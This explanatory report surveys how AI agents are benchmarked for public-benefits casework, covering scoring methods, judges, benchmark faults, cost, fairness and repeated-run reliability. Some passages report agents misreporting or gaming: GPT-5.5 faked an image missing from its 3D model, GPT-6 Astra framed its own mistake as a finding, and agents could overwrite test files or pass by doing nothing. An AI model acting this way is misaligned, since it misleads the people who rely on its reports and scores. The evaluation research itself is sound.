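The τ-bench score for a task is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is either 0 or 1. The factor r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's replies contain all the information the user needed. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a program checks the replies by searching them for specific pieces of text. An agent that updates the file perfectly but never tells the tenant the outcome scores 0, because r_output is 0.

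Database checks take few resources to run and give the same verdict every time, but evaluators learn little from them about how the agent reached the result. An agent could read a neighbour's file without changing any record. *CRM-Agent-Bench* therefore adds checks on the agent's actions, their order and the arguments it passes to its tools. It also has a list of forbidden actions, and an agent fails if it attempts one, even if the tool blocks it. The council would want this check because an agent that tries to start a payment without permission could succeed if someone later widened its permissions.

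Another limitation is that the expected state must be known in advance. *MUA-RL* notes that τ-bench's designers wrote each user instruction so that only one outcome was correct under the policy. Benefit rules often allow more than one. If an officer may disregard some income in cases of hardship, for example, two different awards can both be lawful. The council can list every acceptable end state, which is laborious, or leave such cases out, which limits the score to routine work.

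### Scoring letters and reports

A program cannot easily score a refusal letter, so an expert can write a rubric (a list of criteria) and mark the letter against it. The criteria might be that the letter names the missing document, cites the right rule, gives the deadline for appeal and uses plain language.

The average share of criteria met can overstate how well an agent performs. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports on AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 projects that each involve sorting through emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria, but it met all of them on only 3 per cent of tasks. A letter that meets nine out of ten criteria scores 90 per cent even if the one it misses is the appeal deadline, so the council should make some criteria compulsory. Scoring against a rubric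 also misses any fault its writer did not anticipate, such as an otherwise correct letter addressed to the wrong person.

Experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators often give the rubric to an LLM judge. It can score thousands of letters overnight and, unlike a text search, can recognise that "you have one month to appeal" and "appeals must reach us within a month" mean the same thing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) warns that a judge may favour the output of its own model family, and that the order in which it sees two outputs can affect its choice. The council could use a judge from a different developer and show it each pair of letters in both orders. Neither step would help with faults that the judge lacks the information to detect. If it reads the letter without the case file, it will accept a well-written explanation of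 the wrong income.

In a blind comparison, an expert sees two pieces of work on the same task, one by the agent and one by a human professional, without knowing which is which. The expert then picks the better one or calls a tie. This provides a human baseline without anyone having to define good work in advance. The result is only relative, so if the officer and the agent both overlooked the contract, a bad letter can still win. A hurried grader may also prefer the more fluent letter without recalculating the award.

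### Simulated customers and office software

The original τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, such as cancelling a reservation. Its early scores, from 2024 models, are out of date, but researchers still build on the design and have begun to examine its weakest part, the simulated user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) used the 165 tasks to compare human users with simulated ones and found that they behave differently. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. A simulated tenant probably sends the right contract as soon as the agent asks, while a real one may send last year's, misunderstand the question, or give up. The council could repeat a sample of its test cases with volunteers in the tenant's role to see how much the score drops.

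Such tests are designed for agents with purpose-built tools. If the council's case system is old and has none, the agent must read the screen and click through forms as an officer does. WorkArena, which the software company ServiceNow introduced in 2024, tests this kind of work. The agent uses ServiceNow's office software through a web browser for tasks such as filtering a list, filling in a form or ordering equipment from a catalogue. A program then checks the result. WorkArena's 2024 scores are also out of date.

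More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. So agents are getting faster and better at using software. But 40 minutes is a long time for a form that an officer may complete in five, and more than a quarter of attempts still fail.

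### Professional deliverables

*GDPval* (2025), from OpenAI, is one of two large benchmarks that compare AI output with paid professional work. It covers 44 occupations, some of them in government. OpenAI measured how much of an occupation's work is digital by weighting its tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. Industry experts then wrote tasks from their own field, and other experts compared the results blind. But experts in the same occupation may disagree about what is typical. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of recreation workers. A camp director may think first of activities and equipment, while someone at a city community centre spends much more time on bookings and paperwork.

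By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably done better, according to *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. But Epoch AI was not convinced that this showed AI was ready to take over jobs. It argues that benchmarks have to be quick to run and score, so their tasks are cleaner and more self-contained than ordinary work.

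The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web development. The 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and are worth 144,000 dollars in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

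GPT-5.2, the model that reached parity on GDPval, completed only 2.5 per cent of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare AI with professionals, so the gap must come largely from the choice of work and the standard for passing. The council's own cases will probably produce a different score again. The index contains little that resembles benefits casework, but the council could usefully adapt its standard for passing by asking whether an experienced officer would sign the decision without changes.

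The Remote Labor Index also shows why human evaluators are hard to replace. The Center for AI Safety built an LLM judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge ranked the models correctly, but it accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain. A judge would have to inspect the 3D file to notice this. A similar judge could help the council choose between two versions of its instructions, but the council should not use it to decide whether the agent meets a fixed pass mark.

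### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on the kind of work its staff do. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt and no human help. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent on rubrics that reflect what Epoch expects of its employees.

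Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a task scored at 65 per cent is still a failed task, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. The missing 35 per cent may also be the hard part. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who understands the experiment has to correct such a report, and the time they spend reduces whatever the agent saved.

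In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer ones. None met the employee standard on any task, not even the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the index. An agency choosing between them by index score would have had no reason to prefer either. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, so whether an agent is good enough depends on whom it would replace.

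The study is limited evidence about government work because it covers one small research organisation, whose own staff set the standard. Epoch also dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try, and now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks therefore lean towards those that models cannot yet do, so the result of "none on any task" makes models look less capable than they are. Still, the method would suit the council, which could take 20 recent cases, give the agent what a new caseworker would get, and have team leaders mark the results as they would mark a colleague's.

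### METR's time horizon

METR summarises an agent's ability as a length of time, called its time horizon. Skilled people first complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. The agent then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. An agent with a horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though it may finish them much faster.

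The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. Suppose h is eight hours and b is 1. The agent's chance is then 80 per cent on two-hour tasks, because 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. For a 98 per cent chance, the task must take a person only about ten minutes. A horizon that sounds like a full working day may therefore shrink to a coffee break at the success rate a benefits office needs, and the estimate at 98 per cent relies heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

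In February 2026, Epoch AI expected the horizon to reach about one day by the end of the year. It also reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures but growing at a similar rate, doubling about twice a year. A horizon 100 times shorter than five hours would be three minutes.

The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety checked this against the Remote Labor Index and found that success did not fall as human time rose, so a time horizon would mean little there. Benefits work might be similar. A file with 30 clean payslips takes an officer a long time but is probably easy for an agent, whereas a single unexplained bank transfer may take an officer five minutes but require a lot of judgement. Before relying on a time horizon, the council could time its officers on the test cases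 and check whether the agent does worse on the long ones.

### Faults in well-known benchmarks

All of these designs depend on the test working as intended, and often it doesn't. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and found that faults could distort scores by up to 100 per cent in relative terms. Seven had problems with task validity, the requirement that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Seven had problems with outcome validity, the requirement that a passing score shows the agent completed the task. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

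| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the deliberately impossible tasks | 38 per cent for an agent that returns empty replies |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | Up to 100 per cent without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Test inputs vary too little to expose errors | About 31 points too high |
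| WebArena (websites) | Scoring ignores surplus text, and the LLM judge accepts empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 per cent too high |
| OSWorld (computer use) | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | 28 points too low for one agent on those tasks |

The council can learn the most from the τ-bench fault. Some customers in the test ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes these tasks. It outscored an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which completed 35 per cent of the airline tasks. The text search had a similar weakness, because an agent that recited the entire database would include the right answer.

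The council's test could have the same fault. If 150 of its 500 closed cases ended with no change to the award, an agent that ignores every application would score 30 per cent on a test that checked only the award. The council can first run an agent that does nothing to see which cases it passes, then add a check that only a working agent can satisfy, such as a letter with the correct reason for refusal.

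Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. For the tasks, it recommends clearing all data from the previous run, keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, freezing the environment, and writing an automatic solver to prove each task is possible. Evaluators should also look into odd results, because an easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible, and hard tasks may have a shortcut if they are the only ones agents complete.

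The checklist's advice on checking outcomes varies by scoring method. A text search should not accept "not eligible" as a match for "eligible" or give credit for listing every possible answer. A database check should include records that should not change, and there should be evidence that an LLM judge's scores agree with people's. Under the checklist, reports should include statistical uncertainty, comparisons with baselines and an estimate of how much any remaining fault affects the score.

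When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites, they reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Much of the overestimation came from a check that looked for a particular command in a database log without confirming that the command had run. Their figures describe the benchmarks in mid-2025, and maintainers may have fixed some faults since. The checklist is useful either way, and the council could apply it to its own test in a few days.

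### Scaffold, spending and cost

A score also depends on what the evaluator lets the agent use. For the newer Remote Labor Index results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a scaffold from the model's own developer. It also added a "critic", a separate agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The Center says this improves results because agents tend to overrate their own work. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 4.17 per cent with an older scaffold and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent with the new one, so some of the improvement may be due to the scaffold.

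The Center also set different spending limits, allowing 50 dollars per project for most models and 150 for Fable 5, which costs more per unit of text. It chose these limits so that few projects would run out of money. They suit a test of what each model can do, but not the needs of an agency with only 50 dollars to spend. Carro and colleagues count the budget, along with the tools and settings, among the conditions that define a result.

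Models with similar scores can differ greatly in price. *AI #172* quotes Dawn Song's announcement of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of tasks from 55 occupations. Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Composer 2.5 performed at about the same level but cost about $15.70, $3.80 and $1.33 per task, respectively. If each application cost as much as a benchmark task, a council handling 20,000 applications a year would pay about $314,000 with Fable 5 and $26,600 with Composer 2.5.

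Cost and performance therefore belong on the same chart, with cost per case along one axis and the success rate along the other. *CRM-Agent-Bench* likewise reports cost and waiting time beside its success rate instead of blending them into one index. Suppose the council tests four set-ups:

| Set-up | Correct cases | Agent's cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| A: small model | 84% | 0.20 euros |
| B: large model | 90% | 0.60 euros |
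| C: large model with critic | 89% | 2.40 euros |
| D: largest model with critic | 93% | 3.00 euros |

The council can rule out C because the chart shows that B is both cheaper and more accurate. Choosing among the others depends on what an error costs. If an officer needs 40 euros' worth of time to find and correct one, the total per case is 6.60 euros for A (0.20 + 0.16 × 40), 4.60 for B and 5.80 for D. B is then the best choice, and A, which looked cheapest, is the most expensive of the three. D costs 2.40 euros more per case than B and prevents three more errors in every hundred cases, so it is worth the extra money only when an error costs more than 80 euros. These totals count only the errors that somebody finds, so they leave out unnoticed underpayments to households, which appear in the council's accounts as savings.

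## How well existing benchmarks match public-sector work

Before building its own test, the council would want to know whether a suitable one already exists. Rystrøm and colleagues set out the criteria a benchmark must meet to be useful to a public body. They searched more than 1,300 research papers and found no benchmark that met every criterion.

### Where the criteria come from

The researchers started from seven established theories about public administration and technology adoption. Each had to have a main publication with more than 300 citations, feature in research on AI in government, and add something the others lacked. One holds that front-line officials make policy themselves because rules never settle every case, and that computers shift these choices to the people who design the systems. Another, from economics, breaks a job into tasks to identify which ones a machine could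 take over.

Three of the six criteria concern the tasks in a benchmark:

- Linked tasks: most of the theories divide work into tasks and then reassemble these into jobs or processes. A benchmark should do the same, so that the result of one task feeds into the next.
- Realistic tasks: each task should have the context, tools and constraints of real work, and the whole set should cover the process in the right proportions. Discretionary decisions take up only a small part of a public servant's time, so a test that consists entirely of decisions isn't realistic.
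- Public-sector tasks: public bodies follow unusually strict rules on procedure and documentation, so an agent that does well in a company may do badly in a council.

The other three criteria concern what the benchmark reports: performance, cost and fairness. Cost matters because one agent can be many times more expensive to run than another, and fairness matters because it is both a legal and a public expectation. The cost and fairness criteria are based more on legal and technical research than on the seven theories.

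### From 1,300 papers to none

The researchers searched a preprint server and leading machine-learning conferences for the words "LLM", "benchmark" and "agent". A language model labelled the papers, writing a short analysis before each "yes", "no" or "unknown". It found 518 papers with benchmarks for agents, and the researchers then applied their criteria one after another.

| Criterion | Papers left |
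|---|---|
| Tests agents | 518 |
| Realistic tasks | 308 |
| Linked tasks | 94 |
| Public-sector tasks | 8 |
| Reports both cost and fairness | 0 |

Of the 518 papers, 20.7 per cent reported cost and 1.9 per cent reported fairness. Only one reported both, and it failed at least one of the other criteria. The eight benchmarks with linked public-sector tasks deal with courts, climate finance, logistics and security, so the council would learn little from them about how well agents handle housing benefit.

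### How far the finding holds

To check the model's labels, the researchers labelled 54 of the papers themselves, with two people labelling each paper. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 per cent for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. By convention, a score above 60 per cent indicates at least moderate agreement.

| Criterion | Agreement among experts | Agreement of experts and model | Experts' "yes" rate | Model's "yes" rate |
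|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tasks | 62.6% | 29.2% | 8.8% | 27.3% |
| Realistic tasks | 73.3% | 57.7% | 46.9% | 63.6% |
| Public-sector tasks | 73.2% | 79.3% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Cost | 64.4% | 100% | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| Fairness | 47.8% | 78.5% | 8.8% | 9.1% |

The model labelled tasks as linked about three times as often as the experts did, so the figure of 94 papers is probably much too high. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that lenient labelling makes their conclusion safer, because a benchmark that fails under it would also fail under strict labelling. This argument holds for linked and realistic tasks. But the model was stricter than the experts on public-sector tasks, the criterion that cut the list from 94 papers to eight, so it may have missed some papers that belonged. The count of eight could therefore be too high or too low.

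The main conclusion holds despite the model's errors because few of the 518 papers report fairness and few cover public-sector tasks (about 2 per cent in each case). If the model missed two-thirds of the papers that report fairness and half of those that cover public-sector tasks, the true shares would be about 6 and 4 per cent. Assuming the criteria are independent, the expected number of public-sector benchmarks that report both cost and fairness would then be 518 × 0.06 × 0.207 × 0.04, or about 0.26, before applying the other two criteria. The number would be higher if researchers who study government are more likely to measure fairness. The 1.9 per cent figure for fairness is less certain, since even the experts often disagreed about what counts as a fairness measure.

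Existing benchmarks may still be useful to the council. The written criterion accepts any task that is subject to the same requirements as public-sector work, but the model was told to count only tasks unique to government and to exclude healthcare. Under those instructions, a test of reading payslips would fail because banks read payslips too, even though the council needs this ability. The researchers consider WorkArena, the test of office software, informative for government. They suggest using the criteria to judge how informative a benchmark's score is about public-sector use, and treating each unmet criterion as a reason for caution.

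The researchers also chose the six criteria themselves, and another team might have added the quality of an agent's reasons and records. A benchmark could meet all six without testing whether a refusal letter explains the refusal. The researchers left out robustness, meaning whether performance holds up when conditions change, because papers' definitions of it varied too much. They checked only whether a paper reported a fairness measure, not whether the measure suited the task.

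### What a test of the decision alone leaves out

Rystrøm and colleagues want a benchmark to cover the whole process partly because of the Dutch benefits scandal and Michigan's MIDAS system. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. MIDAS falsely accused more than 20,000 people, many of whom had their wages or tax refunds seized before the errors came to light. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MIDAS had no way to detect when it had too little information.

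Something similar could happen to the council's tenant with the outdated register entry. If the agent never asks for the new contract, it will calculate correctly from the wrong income and award 337 euros instead of 412. A test that supplies the correct income can't reveal this error, because it leaves out the hard part, which is finding that income. The steps after the decision also matter, because if the letter leaves out the appeal deadline, the tenant may miss the chance to have the mistake corrected.

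Small failure rates also add up over a process. Suppose the agent calculates correctly in 97 per cent of cases, reads the documents correctly in 95 per cent, deals properly with missing evidence in 90 per cent and writes a correct letter in 95 per cent. If the failures are independent, the agent gets all four steps right for only 79 per cent of households (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95).

Preparatory steps can be harder than they look. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports on work with a large Canadian child-welfare agency. Language models could help caseworkers trace themes through a family's case, but they could not correctly identify the notes about the family's goals, especially in complex cases. A summary could still read well even if it was based on the wrong notes.

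### Newer tests of agents

Several newer tests come closer to government work. In *TaxBench* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, an agent prepares an American tax return. It receives some of the facts, official guidance and an empty workbook, and must get the remaining facts from a simulated taxpayer who answers only the specific question asked. This is very similar to the council's problem with the missing contract. *TaxBench* was still in development in July, but DAPLab has evaluated nine models and reports that tax filing remains challenging. The benchmark measures whether the final outcome is right, what share of the important fields is right, and in how many returns every important field is right. The last measure is by far the strictest. If every return had 20 important fields and one of them was wrong, field accuracy would be 95 per cent, but no return would have every field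 right.

*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can direct people to suitable social services. The agent talks to a simulated user and searches a database of 3,971 real services in Indiana. The best of seven models, Qwen3.7-Max, chose exactly the right services in 67.5 per cent of conversations, but no model got the full search request right in more than 38.75 per cent. Agents therefore often found the right service despite leaving out or changing one of the person's requirements. In another case, such an error could send someone to an office that won't accept their documents.

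The agents did much worse when users contradicted themselves, for example by saying that Thursday morning both did and did not suit them. Qwen3.7-Max fell from 85 per cent with cooperative users to 42 per cent with contradictory ones. Part of the drop may come from the limit of eight turns, since most models used more than seven on average with contradictory users. On the other hand, the simulated users gave the true answer as soon as the agent asked for clarification, which real applicants may not do.

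The method in *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) is the easiest for the council to copy. The researchers built four sets of files, each for a routine public task: allocating a participatory budget, planning hospital staffing, assembling a course catalogue and monitoring waterways. The files contain matters that need attention, such as pending reviews and gaps in the records, and the researchers can compare any document the agent writes with the records. A public body can build a similar set from its own files without labelling any data.

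Under vague instructions such as "Do what you want", ten models read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. When told to write a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86 per cent of runs but read the records in only half. The instruction was loose enough that a list of file names might have seemed sufficient, but an officer who received such a summary would assume that the agent had read the records.

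Most of the ten models were small or old, so their inactivity may be weak evidence of how current agents behave. Claude Sonnet 4.5, added later, behaved very differently. When told to "have a look at the files and see what needs doing", it worked on at least one of the pending matters in 87 per cent of runs, but in 35 per cent it wrote a file that contradicted the records, which is more dangerous for the council than inactivity.

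Kozachek and Srivastava also compared the results with those from a sandbox without public-service records. The models that produced the most in one setting generally did so in the other (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means the same order). But the correlation for reading the records before acting was only 0.19, so the council could have learned little from a general test about which models do this.

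### Newer tests of answers

Other tests check only what a model says about a rule or a case. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which covers food assistance in the United States, is borderline because models can search the web and ask follow-up questions but do not handle an application. Policy experts validated about seven criteria per question, and the score is the share of criteria met. On 12 October, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 76.9 per cent, at $3.95 per test. MiMo V2.6 Pro scored 68.9 per cent at $0.08 per test.

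These scores depend heavily on how the test works, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better than another. Without search or follow-up questions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53.1 per cent in the first version, which Vals AI has since archived, and 36.6 per cent in the current one. Allowing follow-up questions raised scores by an average of 7.6 percentage points in the first version and 24.5 in the current one. The LLM judge agreed with experts on 80.6 per cent of the criteria they both graded, and when it disagreed it was more often too strict than too lenient.

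Afane and colleagues tested whether models recognise when they lack the facts to decide a case. They wrote questions about unemployment insurance in Colorado using the state's training materials, and left key facts out of 56 per cent of them. With standard instructions, four AI systems correctly declined to decide an average of only 15 per cent of the incomplete cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly declared the claimant ineligible in 68 per cent of these cases. The instructions asked for a "clear determination", which probably encouraged the systems to decide.

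When Afane and colleagues told the models to withhold a decision if critical facts were missing, GPT-5.2 did so correctly in 90 per cent of the incomplete cases, up from 30. But its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85 to 68 per cent because it withheld decisions too often. The researchers' own method lists the facts that the law requires, checks which are present and reviews the gaps before allowing a decision. It reached 89 per cent on both types of case. Evidence in real files is often ambiguous rather than absent, but the council could test its own agent in the same way by removing a document from some of its closed cases.

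Tests of legal rules show further weaknesses. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes LaborBench, a benchmark on unemployment-insurance law across the American states. Leading models scored below 70 per cent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares eight models with a rule-based program on eligibility decisions, including two requirements for British citizenship. All receive the same legislation and applicant data, so the test covers reasoning but not evidence gathering. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) likewise supplies everything needed to calculate an American tax return, and reports that models used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic mistakes and misjudged eligibility. *TaxPraBen* (2026) combines interpretation of the law with calculation in Chinese tax practice.

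*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 models on German texts, including material from public administration. No model led on every criterion, and a model's size did not reliably predict its quality. The study also measured energy use and how open providers are about their models. It lists other national tests, including *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which covers British citizens' questions about policies and services, and MSGABench, which covers Chinese government affairs.

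| Test | Subject | What it tests | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPLab | US tax returns | Agents | Target of more than 50 scenarios |
| Li and colleagues | Social services in Indiana | Agents | 240 conversations |
| Kozachek and Srivastava | Four public-service tasks | Agents | 2,400 runs in the main experiment |
| Vals AI | US food assistance | Answers, with search and follow-up questions | 459 questions, 230 of them used for published scores |
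| Afane and colleagues | Unemployment insurance in Colorado | Answers | 250 questions |
| *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* | British citizens' questions | Answers | 22,000 questions |
| Dalerci and colleagues | German public administration | Answers, summaries and topics | Ten datasets |
| *TaxPraBen* | Chinese tax practice | Answers and calculations | 7,300 items |
| *TaxCalcBench* | US tax returns | Calculations | 51 returns |

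### Choosing a fairness measure

Even if more benchmarks reported fairness, the council would still have to decide which kind it needs. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that the aim in sorting job applications may be equal performance across groups, while in medical diagnosis a minimum level of performance for every group may matter more. In benefits casework, fairness could be measured in at least five ways.

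| Measure | What it requires | What the council must know |
|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | The agent approves the same share of applicants in each group | Each applicant's group |
| Equal error rates | Entitled applicants face the same risk of wrongful refusal in each group, and ineligible ones have the same chance of wrongful approval | The group and the correct decision |
| Equally reliable refusals | The same share of refusals is correct in each group | The group and the correct decision for refused cases |
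| Minimum standard | Accuracy reaches a set level in every group | The group, the correct decision and enough cases from each group |
| Same treatment of matched cases | The result stays the same when only a protected characteristic changes | Pairs of invented or edited applications |

An agent that makes mistakes generally cannot satisfy the first three measures at once if the share of entitled applicants differs between groups. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group A are entitled and 50 of 100 in group B, and in each group the agent wrongly refuses 10 per cent of entitled applicants and wrongly approves 10 per cent of ineligible ones. Error rates are equal, but the agent approves 74 applicants in group A and 50 in group B. Its refusals are also much less reliable in group A, where 8 of 26 are wrong (31 per cent), than in group B, where 5 of 50 are wrong (10 per cent).

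Equal approval rates would be a poor target for the council because the law decides who is entitled, though a gap in approvals is still a reason to investigate. Equal rates of wrongful refusal would be a better target because they compare people with the same legal claim. But the council could equalize these rates by serving one group worse, so it should also set a minimum standard. Matched cases can reveal disparate treatment but not disparate impact.

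*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) has language models distribute tasks in a simulated community and measures how fairly they do it. It uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same and approaches 1 when one person receives everything. Most of the 20 models favoured total output, which led to severe inequality. This measure suits dividing a budget, but not housing benefit, whose rules deliberately give more to households with greater need.

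The council should also apply its chosen measure to the steps before and after the award. If the agent asks recent immigrants for extra documents twice as often as other applicants with equally complete files, both groups may receive the correct amounts, but the immigrants will wait weeks longer for the money.

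## Measuring whether an agent performs the same way every time

Suppose the council runs the agent once on each of its 500 closed cases and it gets 450 right. The score of 90 per cent does not show whether the agent always fails on the same 50 cases or has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any case. To find out, the council has to run each case several times.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

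Besides pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, evaluators use pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. The designers of τ-bench introduced it to measure reliability. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and k is at most n. The evaluator works out the figure for each task and then averages over all tasks.

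Suppose the agent attempts one application ten times and gets it right six times. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. All three runs succeeded in 20 of these groups, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 17 per cent. All three failed in 4 groups, so pass@3 is 116/120, or 97 per cent. Cubing the success rate is simpler and gives 22 per cent for pass^3, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average, because it can count the same successful run more than once.

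Agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k:

| How the agent reaches 90 per cent | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task | almost 100% | 43% |
| It always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80 per cent of the time on the rest | almost 100% | 58% |
| It always succeeds on nine-tenths of the tasks and never on the rest | 90% | 90% |

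Two agents can have the same average success rate but different pass^8, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all eight attempts, averaged across tasks. Suppose both average 90%. If the first agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If the second always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, its pass^8 is the average of 1 and 0.8⁸, or about 58%. An evaluator who knows only the average success rate cannot calculate either figure.

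When the agent handles each application only once, the average is still the right figure to use, and the differences in the table don't matter. Any of the three agents has a 43 per cent chance of getting all eight drafts right for eight different households picked at random.

The council needs pass^k when the agent handles the same case repeatedly. If the agent recalculates every award each month, pass^8 is the chance that a household whose circumstances don't change gets eight correct awards in a row. pass^k is also more relevant than pass@k to equal treatment, since two households with the same facts are in effect two runs of one case. pass@k suits steps whose results are easy to check. For example, the agent could read a blurred payslip several times and keep the reading in which gross pay minus deductions equals net pay.

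Comparing the two figures also helps find the cause of failures. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. The council could send cases like those the agent never solves to officers, and check the tasks it solves only sometimes for unclear instructions.

### Results from repeated runs

Thinkingbox, the business workflow test, has 507 tasks, and its designers ran each of 18 models 20 times per task. According to *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the differences between models are much larger when every run has to succeed:

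| Model | Average success | At least one of 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | not stated here | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | not stated here | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded 20 times in a row on almost half the tasks. If it had the same 66.5 per cent chance on every task, it would have done so on only 0.03 per cent of them, so most of its successes come from tasks it solves dependably. Qwen3.8-27B can solve nearly nine in ten tasks when allowed repeated attempts, but an office could rely on it for only about one in ten. In programming, *SWE Atlas* (2026) likewise reports that scores fall two- to threefold when an agent must succeed on all three attempts instead of at least one.

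Repeated runs also reveal changes that an average hides. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on workflows of this kind. In the banking scenario, its average success rate rose from 48 to 62 per cent. The rate went up on 69 of the 104 tasks but down on 28, though some of these shifts were small enough to be due to chance. If the council changed its agent's instructions and saw a similar rise, it should still check whether some types of household now fare worse.

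### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range that an evaluator calculates by a method that captures the true value in 95 per cent of repeated tests. For a success rate p measured on n independent cases, the usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 450 correct results out of 500, the estimated accuracy is 90 per cent, plus or minus 2.6 points, or roughly 87 to 93 per cent. The council would need four times as many cases to halve the width of this range.

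Running the same cases again is a much less certain way to narrow the interval. Milletarì and Kundu separate the variance of the average score into two parts:

variance = v / M + q / (N × M)

M is the number of cases, N is the number of runs per case, v is how much the true success rate varies between cases, and q is the average variance between runs of the same case. More runs per case reduce only the second part.

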